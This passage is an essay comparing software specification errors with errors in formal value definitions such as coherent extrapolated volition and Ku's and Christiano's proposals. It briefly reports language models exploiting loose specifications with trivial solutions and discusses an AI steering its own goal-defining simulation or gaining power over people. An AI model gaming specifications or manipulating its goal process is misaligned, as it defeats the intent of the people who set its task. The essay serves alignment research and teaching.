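# How formal definitions of human values differ from software specifications

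## What a specification error is

A software specification states precisely what a program must do, so that someone can check the program against it. Where failure would do serious harm, as in aircraft, engineers sometimes test the program and also prove mathematically that it meets its specification. Even with a flawless proof, the program can still do harm, because the specification may require the wrong thing.

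Some proposals for advanced AI replace the specification with a value definition, a formal expression meant to pick out what a person or humanity values, or would value under ideal conditions. Such a definition can also be wrong. Software is a natural comparison for anyone judging one, because people have spent half a century learning how software specifications go wrong. How far that experience applies to value definitions depends on what engineers rely on to find errors, so the discussion starts with software.

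### Specification, verification and validation

*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) defines a specification as a logical proposition about a program's input and output alone, which leaves the choice of algorithm open. A specification usually has a precondition, which describes the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which describes how the output must relate to the input. For a program that looks up a number in a sorted list, the precondition is that the list is sorted, and the postcondition is that the program returns the first position at which the number occurs, or −1 if it does not occur. In effect, a specification divides all pairs of input and output into those it allows and those it forbids.

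Formal verification is mathematical proof, usually checked by machine, that a program satisfies its specification. The proof covers every input that the precondition admits. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes testing as comparing a program with its specification on finitely many inputs, so a program that passes every test may still fail on an untested input. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed in 1969 that tests can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none.

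Validation, the other task, means checking that the specification itself is right. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) trace the distinction to the software engineer Barry Boehm, who used verification to mean building the product right and validation to mean building the right product. Some industrial standards use the terms differently. IEC 61508, quoted in *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, a chapter on safety standards, defines "software validation" as confirming that the software satisfies its safety requirements specification, which Boehm would have called verification. According to the chapter, this leaves the standards with no word for software that fulfils its specification but behaves badly in a situation the specification never covered. Boehm's usage covers that case under validation.

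A proof cannot show that a specification matches the wish behind it, because a verifier works only on the program and the specification, and neither contains that wish. If an engineer writes the wish down formally, the result is a second, higher specification. The engineer can now prove that the lower specification follows from the higher one, but still has no proof that the higher one matches the wish. At some point a person has to compare a formal text with something that is not formal.

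Amster and colleagues used a test set that includes 182 pairs, each made up of an English requirement and a formal contract (a precondition and postcondition attached to a piece of code). In each pair, one side had been deliberately changed so that the two no longer matched. The verifier still accepted the code in all 182 cases. The pairs were chosen for this property, so the result doesn't measure how often such errors occur in practice, but it does show that they can coexist with a valid proof.

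### The sorting example

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and writes the postcondition that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it. In symbols, if *y* is the output, then *y*ᵢ ≤ *y*ⱼ for any two positions *i* < *j*.

A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list satisfies the postcondition for every input, because an empty list has no elements that could be out of order. A verifier will correctly accept this program, since it meets the specification. The mistake is a specification error, which is a difference between what the specification requires and what its writer meant it to require.

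We can fix the specification by adding a second condition, that every number must occur as many times in the output as in the input. If the input is 3, 1, 2, the empty list now fails because it doesn't contain the 3, and only 1, 2, 3 passes both conditions.

Even the repair takes care. In a 1976 paper appended to *Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors* (Gerhart, 1976), Gerhart and Lawrence Yelowitz list three facts about rearranged lists that proofs often use. A list is a rearrangement of itself, swapping two of its elements gives a rearrangement, and a rearrangement of a rearrangement is a rearrangement. All three remain true if "is a rearrangement of" is replaced by "has the same sum as". A specification that defined "same items" by those facts alone would therefore allow 2, 2, 2 as the sorted form of 3, 1, 2.

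Gerhart and Yelowitz found that several well-known publications on program proving, some by leading figures in the field, had specified sorting by order alone. A program that overwrites every element with zero satisfies such a specification. The omission was often for convenience, because the "same items" condition is awkward to prove and a reader can usually see by inspection that a sorting program only moves elements around. Gerhart and Yelowitz did not object to splitting the proof in two, provided the author stated that order was only half of what sorting means.

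Gerhart had made the same kind of mistake. She had proved the correctness of a program that generates magic squares, which are grids of numbers whose rows, columns and main diagonals all have the same sum. Her specification left out the requirement that the grid contain each whole number from 1 to *N*² once. By her own account, she had become absorbed in a difficult proof and forgotten it. She noticed after hearing of a professor who had set the same incomplete specification as homework. One student handed in a program that filled the grid with zeros, and the professor had to concede that it met the specification.

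The error in these cases is easy to recognize once someone points to an output. Anyone can see that an empty list is not the sorted form of 3, 1, 2, without knowing logic or the theory of sorting, or having read the specification. This is an external check, meaning evidence about correctness that does not come from the definition or the theory behind it. The hard part was getting someone to look at an output. The faulty specifications had got past referees and readers, who were following the proofs and had no reason to imagine a program that returns an empty list.

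That excuse is weaker now that people no longer write all the programs. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models thousands of formal specifications and had them produce code together with a proof. When a specification was loose enough to allow a trivial solution, the models sometimes gave one. Bursuc and colleagues count these solutions as correct, because the models had only the specification to go on and did what it required. A careless omission that a human programmer would have fixed without comment now ends up in the product.

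### Three kinds of error

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise way to describe such failures. *R* is the set of input–output pairs that the user would accept, and *F* is the set that the formal specification accepts. The specification is faithful when *F* = *R*.

A specification allows too much when *F* contains a pair that *R* does not. Order-only sorting is one example. Another is a specification of a test for prime numbers, which Gerhart and Yelowitz took from a paper demonstrating an automatic verifier. The program was supposed to set a variable *J* to 0 if a given number was prime and to 1 if it was not. The formal specification gave the conditions that had to hold if *J* was 0 and those that had to hold if *J* was 1, but it did not require *J* to be either. A program that sets *J* to 2 and stops therefore satisfies it. Errors of this kind are dangerous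 because a wrong program can pass verification with nothing to draw attention to the mistake.

A specification forbids too much when *R* contains a pair that *F* does not. Suppose the sorting specification required each number to be strictly larger than the one before. The list 2, 1, 2 would then have no acceptable output, because its sorted form contains 2 twice in a row. This error is easy to notice, since a correct program fails to verify and somebody has to find out why. It is harder to notice when the specification rules out only some of several good answers, because a programmer can comply without seeing what was lost. Rushby (1993), in *Formal Methods and the Certification of Critical Systems*, a report for aviation regulators, considers such overspecification one of the most common faults in formal specifications and one of the least likely to be caught in review.

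A specification states the wrong property when it requires something other than what the user asked for. Amster and colleagues give the example of a program that should remove the first element of a list, but a wrong index in the contract requires it to remove the last. For the input 4, 5, 6, the contract rejects the correct output, 5, 6, and accepts only 4, 5, so it is both too permissive and too restrictive. This is a separate kind of error because adding or deleting a condition won't fix it, and somebody has to replace the property.

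Errors in the precondition can mislead, because a stricter precondition demands less of the program. Agarwal and colleagues describe a specification for list lookup whose precondition admits only strictly increasing lists, which excludes valid lists such as 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. A program has to be proved correct only for inputs that meet the precondition, so one that verifies against this specification could behave in any way when the list contains a repeated number. A verification report that leaves out the preconditions is therefore hard to interpret.

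Rushby adds a case that fits none of these, in which a specification states exactly what its writers wanted, but they wanted the wrong thing. Comparing the specification with their intention can't reveal the error, because the two match. Finding it requires another standard, such as what happens when people use the product.

### Consistency and fidelity

Rushby splits validation into the questions of whether a specification means anything (internal consistency) and whether it means what its writers intended (external fidelity).

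A specification is inconsistent if both a statement and its negation follow from it. The overly strict sorting specification becomes inconsistent once it includes the second condition and applies to every list. For the input 2, 2, the "same items" condition requires the output 2, 2, but strictly increasing order requires 2 to be smaller than 2. In ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent specification constrains nothing. Engineers can look for inconsistency without consulting anyone, because all the evidence is in the text. One way to rule it out is to find a program that satisfies the specification. For example, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the order-only sorting specification, so that specification is consistent.

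A specification can pass every test of consistency and still be useless. Checking its fidelity requires something to compare it with. When a detailed design implements a more abstract specification, a proof can show whether the design is faithful to it. The top-level specification has nothing more abstract above it, so Rushby concludes that its fidelity cannot be definitively proved. People who understand the problem have to examine the specification from several sides and probe its consequences until they are satisfied.

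### What an engineer has to go on

Four things make that examination possible in ordinary software.

1. There is an intended behavior. The person who wants a list sorted had something in mind before anyone wrote a formula. The intention may have gaps. Rushby mentions records that tie in the ordering, where it is unclear whether they must keep their original sequence. But when the question comes up, somebody can decide whether it matters for the application at hand.
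2. There are people who can judge. For sorting, that is nearly everyone. For an aircraft system it is the engineers who know the aircraft, often with a specialist beside them to explain the notation.
3. There are cases to run, with known right and wrong answers. Agarwal and colleagues checked specifications for programming-contest problems against the official tests and against inputs that competitors had devised to break one another's solutions.
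4. There is a chance to correct after release. Hoare (1996), surveying how engineers actually make software reliable, listed the removal of errors from products already in widespread use alongside design review and targeted testing. He found that formal proof played only a small direct part in large-scale programming.

The chance to correct an error can come years after it begins. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure in the English breast-screening programme that became public in 2018. According to the Health Secretary, women aged 68 to 71 had been missing invitations since 2009. An estimated 135 to 270 women may have had their lives shortened. The final report traced the error to a mismatch between how the national service specifications expressed age and how the computer system defined it. There was a fact about whom the service was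 supposed to invite, and people could see the fault once they compared the invitations with it.

Neither the specification nor the proof provides an intended result to compare against, people competent to judge, cases with known answers, or time to correct a mistake. A value definition is meant to capture what people value, perhaps after reflection that nobody has yet carried out, so it is unclear whether these four things still exist for it.

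## How formal definitions of human values are built

The simplest definition of human values would be a list of the things people care about, with a weight for each. That list would need far more entries than a specification of sorting, which needs only two conditions, and experts on program proving still left out one of those.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an early paper on what an advanced AI should aim at, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) argues that a short list of moral principles would leave out most of what people value. Suppose a function *U*(*x*) measures how much a person likes a state of the world *x*, and is the sum of 245 parts, one for each drive in human psychology. A programmer who writes down ten moral principles gives the AI, at best, rough copies of ten parts and omits the other 235. An AI that maximizes those ten will give up any amount of the rest for a small gain, so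 it might keep people safe by taking away their liberty. In software terms, the specification allows too much. Yudkowsky adds that human minds don't actually work by utility functions, so the choice of formalism already introduces some error.

A list also locks in the opinions of whoever wrote it. Yudkowsky points out that living people remember racially segregated buses, and asks which ordinary practices of today will look as bad later. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia article on the same proposal, gives the example of ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence to bring about glorious deaths in battle. Telling the machine to work out what is right wouldn't have helped them, because a program needs a question it can compute, and the word "right" doesn't specify one. Telling it to adopt whatever people would believe in a thousand years wouldn't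 have worked either, because the machine's own actions would influence those beliefs, and people might by then have damaged their minds while trying to improve them. The Greeks would have needed a rule for telling which changes of mind are improvements. One candidate rule counts a change as an improvement if it comes from learning a fact.

A rule of this kind is an idealization, which moves from people's present judgments to those they would reach under better conditions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general approach indirect normativity. One example, from the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity*, is to specify an AI's values as whatever a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. The approach covers what a list would miss, and it may also make agreement easier. Arbital gives the analogy of two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but would both accept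 the result of a good experiment. People who disagree about values might likewise accept a procedure, though they might change their minds after seeing its results.

### The informal ancestor

Yudkowsky starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred chooses box A, but in a clear sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what he wants in this sense his volition. Finding it means asking what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

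Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends the question to all of humanity and to much larger changes. Under CEV, the AI should do what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured together. The clause about the people we wished we were covers cases like that of Fred, who decides to kill Steve. Fred says he wants to protect others from Steve, but the real cause is hatred, which Fred believes never justifies killing. With less hatred, he would be horrified by the plan, so his extrapolated volition does not include it. The definition has people mature together because they change their minds by talking to each other, and someone who reflected alone in a cell might end up with different values.

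The AI then acts only where the results are predictable and people's wishes agree. Agreement depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a weak, confused preference held by 60 percent of people could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. People's extrapolated wishes can also change or replace the extrapolation process itself, so Yudkowsky hoped that the first version would only have to be good enough to find a better one.

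None of this is a formula. Yudkowsky describes the procedure that turns a brain state into a volition as "something complicated", and warns that naming it proves nothing about it, because the same name could be given to a procedure that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and reads his wishes from the movement of the leaves. Arbital concedes that even phrases like "know more" seem complicated and value-laden, and suggests that an AI would have to learn what they mean because nobody could specify them formally. June Ku and Paul Christiano still each tried to specify something of this kind.

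### MetaEthical.AI

In 2019, June Ku released MetaEthical.AI, a program for an imaginary computer with unlimited computing power. She wrote it in setlX, a language based on set theory, so the code can serve both as a program and as a mathematical definition. Its main function takes a model of the world and a set of models of brains, and returns a utility function for an AI to maximize. Ku outlines the program's steps in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019).

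The inputs are causal models as the computer scientist Judea Pearl defines them. A causal model specifies how each variable depends on others, so it can be used to work out what would happen if one of them were different. Ku assumes a complete, low-level model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. Nobody has such a model, so she imagines an oracle supplying it, though she thinks detailed emulations of whole brains would probably also work.

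A low-level model of a brain says which cells fire and when, but contains no beliefs or desires. Ku is a functionalist, which means she thinks a physical state is a belief or a desire if it plays the right role. To find the roles, the program looks for a decision algorithm, a mathematical object with degrees of belief, preferences and rules for choosing, that the brain can be said to carry out. There must be a translation *f* from brain states to states of the algorithm. If *T* moves the brain from one state to the next and *D* does the same for the algorithm, then for every brain state *b*

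*f*(*T*(*b*)) = *D*(*f*(*b*)).

Running the brain forward and then translating has to give the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm.

Many algorithms can pass this test for the same brain. Suppose a woman takes a carton of orange juice out of the refrigerator. She may want juice and believe the carton contains it, want milk and be mistaken about the carton, or just want to make those exact arm movements. Ku's program chooses between these readings by several criteria. One is compression, meaning that a short description of the algorithm should account for a lot of what the brain does. The arm-movement reading scores poorly on compression because it needs a new desire for every movement. Other criteria reflect what philosophers call charity. The algorithm should have coherent probabilities and choose sensible means to its ends, including when it makes choices about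 its own values. A last criterion, ambition, favors algorithms that explain as much as possible, so that the program doesn't choose one that describes only a small, coherent part of the brain.

When people really are irrational, charity can lead the program to treat their mistakes as values. Suppose a gambler bets on red because black has come up five times in a row. She may be making a mistake about probability, but the program could also interpret her as having coherent beliefs and liking to bet on red after a run of black. The second interpretation is more charitable, and whether the program selects it depends on how much weight charity gets relative to compression.

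Compression also makes the definition uncomputable. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity, since a very short program can print them. No program can compute this length for all data, because that would require ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether those programs will ever finish running. Ku says Kolmogorov complexity is the only uncomputable part she knows of, and that a finite approximation could replace it. Choosing the approximation would be a further decision, since two approximations may rank the candidate algorithms differently.

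Everything else should be computable in principle, though Ku describes the amount of computation required as "super-duper exponentially exponential". The program covers a brain's responses to all possible inputs. With only 300 sensory channels, each on or off, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible inputs at a single moment, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Ku has written automated tests for some of the simpler functions, but nobody can run the whole program.

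The next step is to find out what the algorithm's beliefs and desires are about. Ku begins with sense data. In the simplest case, a mental state refers only to its own occurrence. A brain can refer to things outside itself when "the cause of these sensations" explains its reasoning better than "these sensations" does. Someone who expects a cup to stay on the table when she shuts her eyes is reasoning about the cause of her sensations. More complicated concepts are logical and causal combinations of simpler ones.

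This is a version of descriptivism, the theory that a concept picks out whatever fits a description the thinker has in mind. In Ku's example, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may refer to the same animals but still differ in meaning, because they have different intensions. An intension is a rule that determines what a concept would refer to in each possible world. In rival theories, a concept refers to whatever outside the head causes it in the right way. Ku has to choose a theory because the AI needs a ranking of events in the world, and the brain supplies only a ranking of concepts.

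After describing the person as she is, the program idealizes her values using her higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to value or how to decide. Ku first tried to extract these from the brain and apply them directly, but came to think that brains are too messy for that. The program now simulates every possible continuation of the person and combines the values they end up with. A continuation gets more weight if its changes of mind satisfy her higher-order criteria, if it is still recognizably the same agent, and if it is likely.

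Suppose a woman distrusts foreigners but also believes that she should judge people by what they do. In one continuation she notices the conflict and drops the distrust, which fits her criteria well. In another she loses the distrust after a blow to the head. Her values change in the same way, but not because of her criteria, so Ku would call the change a distortion and give that continuation little weight.

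A reader asked Ku how the program could tell a distortion from a genuine value, since what one person considers a bias, another may consider a taste. She answered that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the higher-order criteria. She expects this definition to cover noise and bias, though it doesn't mention them. The definition is precise, but it depends heavily on the earlier step that attributed those criteria to the brain. Ku leaves open what people's criteria are, but suspects they amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, in which a person's principles and particular judgments support one another.

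The last step combines different people's rankings with a social welfare function, a rule that turns many rankings into one. The program has already used such a rule to combine the continuations of a single person. Ku compares the result to a center of gravity between everyone's rankings. Her first version ranked only definite outcomes, and a reader soon noticed that it left out gambles.

The result also depends on how the model divides the world into outcomes, which Ku takes as given. Suppose the distance between two people's rankings is the number of pairs they put in opposite order. If one person prefers a park to a road and the other prefers the road, they disagree about one pair. Listing a road with white markings and a road with yellow markings as separate outcomes raises this to two pairs, which can move the center of gravity even though neither person cares about the color.

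### Christiano's formalization

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) claimed that his definition was, to his knowledge, the first precise statement of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) summarizes a construction that starts with a mathematical model of one human brain and an environment in which that brain can spend centuries thinking about what is good. Whatever the person concludes there defines the AI's goal. Specifying the person is difficult because a formula can't refer to anyone directly. One method is to include a large set of measurements of someone's brain in the definition and use the simplest program that reproduces them to represent that person, even in situations the measurements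 didn't cover. Unlike Ku's approach, this method doesn't require a theory of what the person believes or wants.

Besides time, the simulated environment gives the person very powerful computers, which they can use to do research, run further simulations, or build better minds to carry on the work. If the original person isn't wise enough to define what is good, the hope is that they can create something that is.

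Christiano has said that the process probably produces only a number, which the AI then tries to maximize, though summaries often describe the output as a utility function. The mathematical definition fixes this number, but the number can still depend on the AI, because the simulated people can model worlds that contain the AI, work out what it does there and score the result. An early reader worried that the AI might also steer the simulated person toward a number that is easy to make large. One reply was that the initial program should take no input from the AI.

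The AI would only have to reason about what this program would produce, not run it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the definition to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. Nobody could count them, but the number is definite, and mathematicians can estimate it closely with a simple formula. No such formula exists for centuries of human thought, but in 2012 Christiano hoped that an AI as clever as its makers could reason about the definition as they do, perhaps by watching people or asking them.

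Ku objects that Christiano's design simulates the whole person, including their biases. The simulated people may grow wiser, but they might also stagnate, slowly go mad in such strange surroundings, or end up with values that have little to do with those of the originals. She would rather identify the part of the mind that reasons about values and extrapolate only that. This requires a theory of which part that is, whereas Christiano can leave the question to the simulated people. One of Ku's readers, unconvinced by her assumptions about what values are, preferred his design for this reason.

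Christiano later changed the approach in work on getting AI systems to report what they know. His main reason was that an AI might be able to gain power over people but unable to reason about such an abstract definition. He also had a smaller worry, similar to Ku's, that the simulated people would live so differently from real people that they might reach bad, or at least different, conclusions.

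The newer version relies on predictions the AI should be good at making. A person living in the real world, protected by an AI, chooses a future person whose judgment she trusts, who chooses another, and so on. Ideally each of them only has to say what they want their own future to look like. The AI predicts these answers and uses them to evaluate its options.

A reader pointed out that the chain might lead to somebody in a very improbable world, whom the AI would have no other reason to understand. Christiano replied that he wanted the people in the chain to closely resemble those who would actually exist. He considered a different problem unsolved. People late in the chain may realize that something went wrong in their past, but they have a motive not to report it, because the AI would then choose a different future in which they never exist, and Christiano did not think the strong form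 of the proposal could work. The newer version also gives up the kind of precision he aimed for in 2012, when the definition was code that would produce the answer if run for long enough.

### Where an error could sit

A programmer can make an ordinary mistake in any of these steps, such as a misplaced index or a missing condition. The table lists the places where the formula also assumes an answer to a philosophical question, so code without bugs could still give the wrong result.

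| Clause | What the definition settles | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **MetaEthical.AI** | | |
| Whose values count | Those of adult humans | Children and animals matter only as far as adults care about them |
| What a brain believes and wants | Whatever the most compact and charitable algorithm has | A mistake passes for a taste |
| What concepts refer to | Whatever fits a description built from sense data | The AI provides the experience of friendship without any friends |
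| What makes values better | The person's own higher-order criteria | Someone raised in a cult may have criteria that protect its teaching |
| What counts as distortion | Any change that those criteria don't govern | The program discounts what people learn from grief or parenthood |
| How much each continuation counts | A balance of the person's criteria, identity and likelihood | Too little weight on identity lets in a stranger's values, and too much preserves present prejudices |
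| Which outcomes are distinct | The division that the world model supplies | Irrelevant distinctions shift the compromise |
| How to combine people | A center of gravity between rankings | Rankings don't record how strongly people feel |
| **Christiano's 2012 definition** | | |
| Whose values count | Those of one person and whatever that person creates | The person is selfish or has a moral blind spot |
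| What belongs in the model | A simplified or inferred brain | The model leaves out something that moral judgment needs |
| Where the person thinks | A simulation with powerful computers | Isolation or power changes the person for the worse |
| When thinking ends | After a fixed time or when the person decides | The process stops too early, or after the person's values have drifted |
| What the AI accepts | The final output, whatever it is | A late delusion becomes the AI's goal |

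Some of these choices look technical but require ethical judgment. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of whether the model should include hunger. One reason to leave it out is that hungry people are less generous and think less clearly. But the capacity to suffer, including from hunger, may be part of what makes people care about others, and a mind without it might reach less compassionate conclusions. An engineer who drops hunger to keep the model simple is making an ethical choice, perhaps without noticing. The length of the simulation is a similar case, and hardly anyone has an intuition about how many centuries a simulated person should spend thinking about right and wrong.

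These details would matter much less if careful thought led to the same conclusions from almost any starting point. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* allows that the right values might stand out so clearly that nearly every thinker would eventually find them, but treats this as too uncertain to stake the future on. Ku expects people's criteria to overlap because of their shared evolution, but still to differ in subtle ways.

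At least one clause of this kind has turned out to matter a great deal. Bostrom had proposed settling moral disagreements with a kind of parliament. Its delegates bargain, and if they fail to agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. People had discussed using this to combine volitions in CEV. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that if 1 percent of people sincerely wanted to create a hell for everyone else, the lottery could let them dictate terms. Suppose that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good, and that any other dictator would create the good future. For everyone else, the lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than no future at all, so they would accept almost any deal to avoid it. In a 2023 note he added to the Arbital article, Yudkowsky agreed that this ruled out the lottery as a starting point. He wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot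 such a problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

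## Deciding what would make a value definition wrong

Cederborg's objection to the lottery succeeded because nobody who followed the arithmetic wanted to defend the result. Other surprising results would be harder to judge. Suppose a value definition implies that parents should care no more about their own children than about anyone else's. Nearly every parent would object, and the formula may indeed omit something, such as the value of a close relationship. But people who knew more and thought for longer might come to see favoring one's own children as a prejudice, in which case the definition would be right on this point.

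This problem doesn't arise with sorting, because we can tell that an empty list is not the sorted form of 3, 1, 2 without asking whether a wiser person would accept it.

### The argument that there is no external check

Written out in steps, the contrast becomes an argument.

1. To discover that a specification is wrong, someone has to compare it with a standard that comes from neither the specification nor the theory behind it.
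2. For a software specification, this standard is behavior that somebody intends and can recognize.
3. For an idealized value definition, the standard is the judgments people would make under better conditions, and nobody has made those judgments yet.
4. The purpose of idealizing is to change some of the judgments people make now.
5. So when the definition conflicts with a present judgment, the conflict may be an error, or it may be the improvement that the idealization was meant to deliver.
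6. Nothing else available today shows which of the two it is.
7. Therefore nobody can establish by an external check that such a conflict is an error.

Agreement with present judgment doesn't show that a value definition is right either. The ancient Greek programmers in Arbital's example would have been pleased with a definition that recommended glorious deaths in battle.

The argument doesn't apply to a definition that only records what people value now, since they can say whether the record is accurate. Nor does it apply to faults visible in the text itself, such as contradictions. For everything else, the argument depends heavily on the claim that nothing available today could settle a conflict. Whether that claim is true depends on whether the definition has to match the judgments people make now, the outcome of an ideal process, or moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone thinks.

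### Present judgments

Not every opinion is a good standard, and the philosopher John Rawls proposed using what he called considered judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that people make these when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain from the answer. By this standard, a value definition can be wrong, and people can find out by comparing its results with their considered judgments. The parents' objection would show that the definition is wrong, provided they had thought about it calmly and set their own interests aside.

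Under this standard, idealization does little more than remove panic, ignorance and self-interest. A person can meet all of Rawls's conditions and still be confident in a terrible judgment. Rawls treated even the conviction that racial discrimination is wrong as one of the "provisional fixed points" that further thought could in principle overturn.

Present judgments also have gaps. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values rather than having them stored. A mother may never have considered how much of her child's education she would give up to save a stranger's child from hunger. Her answer may depend on whether the question mentions the hungry child or the lost schooling first. If she had no view before someone asked, the definition could not have been wrong about her view.

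It seems better to treat present judgments as evidence. If a definition conflicts with a firm, widely shared judgment, that is a reason to suspect an error in the definition. The reason is weaker the more one expects reflection to change people's judgments.

### The outcome of an ideal process

Under the second standard, a definition is right if it returns what people would conclude after an ideal process of reflection. It can be wrong only if its formula is meant to describe that ideal rather than create it.

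If the formula itself determines what is ideal, whatever it outputs is correct. In Christiano's 2012 design, the simulated person's conclusion would be right even if she had gone insane halfway through. The only possible mistakes would be coding errors. Ku wrote automated tests to catch these errors, and estimates in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* that they cover about 42 percent of the program's procedures. The tests can show that a function doesn't do what Ku intended, but not whether she intended the right thing.

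If the formula is meant to describe an ideal that exists apart from it, it can describe that ideal incorrectly. Christiano's worry that isolation might change the simulated person for the worse makes sense only on this view, because it assumes that some other process would be better. Someone then has to specify that process.

Each person could choose their own idealization process now, but people can be torn about how they want to change, and they can choose badly. A man might want a process that shields him from any doubt about his religion, and if his present choice defines the ideal, nobody could call this a mistake. The definition could instead use the process he would choose after idealization, but working out that choice already requires an idealization process. Requiring people to approve of the process after they have been through it doesn't help much. A process that turned them into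 fanatics would pass, because fanatics tend to be glad they changed.

Even if everyone agreed on a process, nobody has carried it out, so a definition can be wrong by this standard without anyone being able to check its result against the right one.

### Moral facts

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are correct, a value definition could perfectly predict what everyone would conclude after ideal reflection and still be wrong, because everyone could be mistaken.

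It is hard to see how anyone could tell whether a value definition gets moral facts wrong, because no instrument detects moral wrongness. People would have to rely on moral judgment and argument. Agreement among thinkers who started from different views would help, as it does when separate laboratories get the same measurement, unless it came from their shared evolutionary history. Ku expects people's criteria to overlap because of that history, and such overlap would show little about moral facts.

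Some philosophers, called quietists, think the demand for an outside check on ethics is confused. As Sepielli describes their view in *Quietism and Counter-Normativity*, only ethically relevant considerations can bear on which ethical views to accept, and theories about what moral properties are or what moral words mean are generally not ethically relevant. To find out whether parents may favor their children, quietists would think about parents and children rather than look for support outside ethics.

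Quietism is a good reply to someone who wants all of ethics proved from the outside. But an external check on a value definition only has to come from outside the definition, not from outside ethics, so ordinary moral argument qualifies. However, people would conduct that argument with their present knowledge and abilities, while the definition is supposed to capture what they would think with better ones. Quietism doesn't settle which should be revised when the two conflict.

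There is also no agreement on which standard is correct. *A Conflict Between AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence* points out that every proposed theory of the nature of values rests on flawed or inconclusive arguments, and concludes that we should remain uncertain for now. Someone judging a definition should at least find out which standard its author had in mind. The result about parents is an error by the standard of present judgments, but could be a success by either of the other two.

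### Bias or taste

The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale in Ku's program, which has to separate genuine changes in a person's values from distortions. One reader objected that "One person's bias may be another person's taste". Ku answered that any change not governed by the person's own higher-order criteria counts as a distortion.

The reader asked whether one of these criteria could itself be a distortion. Ku said she wouldn't call it one, even if the person ended up rejecting it. She compared a rejected criterion to a reason that has some force but is outweighed by stronger reasons. People can judge whether a criterion is rational only by using another criterion or by applying the criterion to itself. She also said she didn't mean "distortion" to cover every kind of irrationality. The program has to simulate a person in particular circumstances, and Ku wanted a way to discount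 the influence of those circumstances on the person.

Suppose a vegetarian spends a year working on a farm and starts eating meat. One friend thinks she has learned something about animals, and another thinks she has just got used to killing them. On Ku's account, the answer depends on the woman's own standards. The change counts as genuine if she trusts close experience to improve her views, but as a distortion if she believes that familiarity dulls the conscience. If she has never thought about it, the program has to find a standard implicit in the way she reasons.

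People can usually identify a bias because there is a fact to compare it with. In one optical illusion, two lines look unequal, but a ruler shows that they are the same length. Ku's definition uses the woman's criteria in place of the ruler, so it can give an answer where her friends can't agree. But a friend who doubts the answer has no separate fact to check it against, and the quality of the answer depends on how well the program reads her criteria.

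Getting that reading right is difficult. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that human behavior, even combined with a preference for simple explanations, is not enough to separate people's values from their mistakes. Suppose *R*(*a*) measures how much a person values an option *a*, and she always picks the option with the highest *R*. A person with the opposite values, −*R*, who always picks what she values least makes the same choices, because the option with the highest *R* has the lowest −*R*. The second description is hardly more complicated than the first, so preferring simple explanations isn't enough to rule it out.

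Ku's program also has a model of the brain and a preference for charitable readings, which should rule out interpreting a person as always wrong about how to get what she wants. But charity is an assumption that Ku adds to the data, and as with the gambler who bets on red, it may determine whether the vegetarian's change counts as bias or taste.

### Comparing the program with our concept of "ought"

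Ku has suggested a way to check her theory through conceptual analysis, which turns an unclear question into a well-defined one. She thinks the rest of philosophy is reasoning about what we ought to do, feel or believe. People should be able to use her theory of concepts to work out what they mean by "ought", and could then compare this with the account of "ought" programmed into the AI. If the two match, the AI is at least trying to answer the question people are asking.

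She hopes to extend the check to cases where people ought to change their concept. Ideally, the program would contain a self-correcting theory, so that an adequate starting point would eventually lead to the right one. She also wants the AI to show its work and to solve unrelated philosophical problems, so that people could assess its reasoning on those too.

The check is meaningful because the program could fail it. If the theory implied that most people use "ought" to mean "God commands", that result would not match an account based on a person's higher-order criteria, and Ku would have to change something.

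The check relies on the same theory of concepts that the program uses. If Ku's descriptivism is mistaken, and "ought" refers to whatever has shaped its use in the right way, her method could get the concept wrong and still produce a match. Similarly, someone who translates a letter with a faulty dictionary may recover the original perfectly by translating it back with the same dictionary.

*Against Metasemantics-First Moral Epistemology* (Hambly and Yeo, 2025) examines arguments similar to Ku's, though it doesn't discuss Ku. Such an argument starts from a theory of what makes the word "right" refer to one property and not another. It adds that some property, such as satisfying the most desires, meets the theory's conditions, and concludes that an action is right exactly when it has that property. Hambly and Yeo argue that even if someone has good reason to believe the premises, the argument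 doesn't pass that support on to its conclusion. They give three reasons.

- People don't normally accept that a property matters morally until they have considered whether it does. They might look at cases, for example, or think about the property directly. The argument skips this step.
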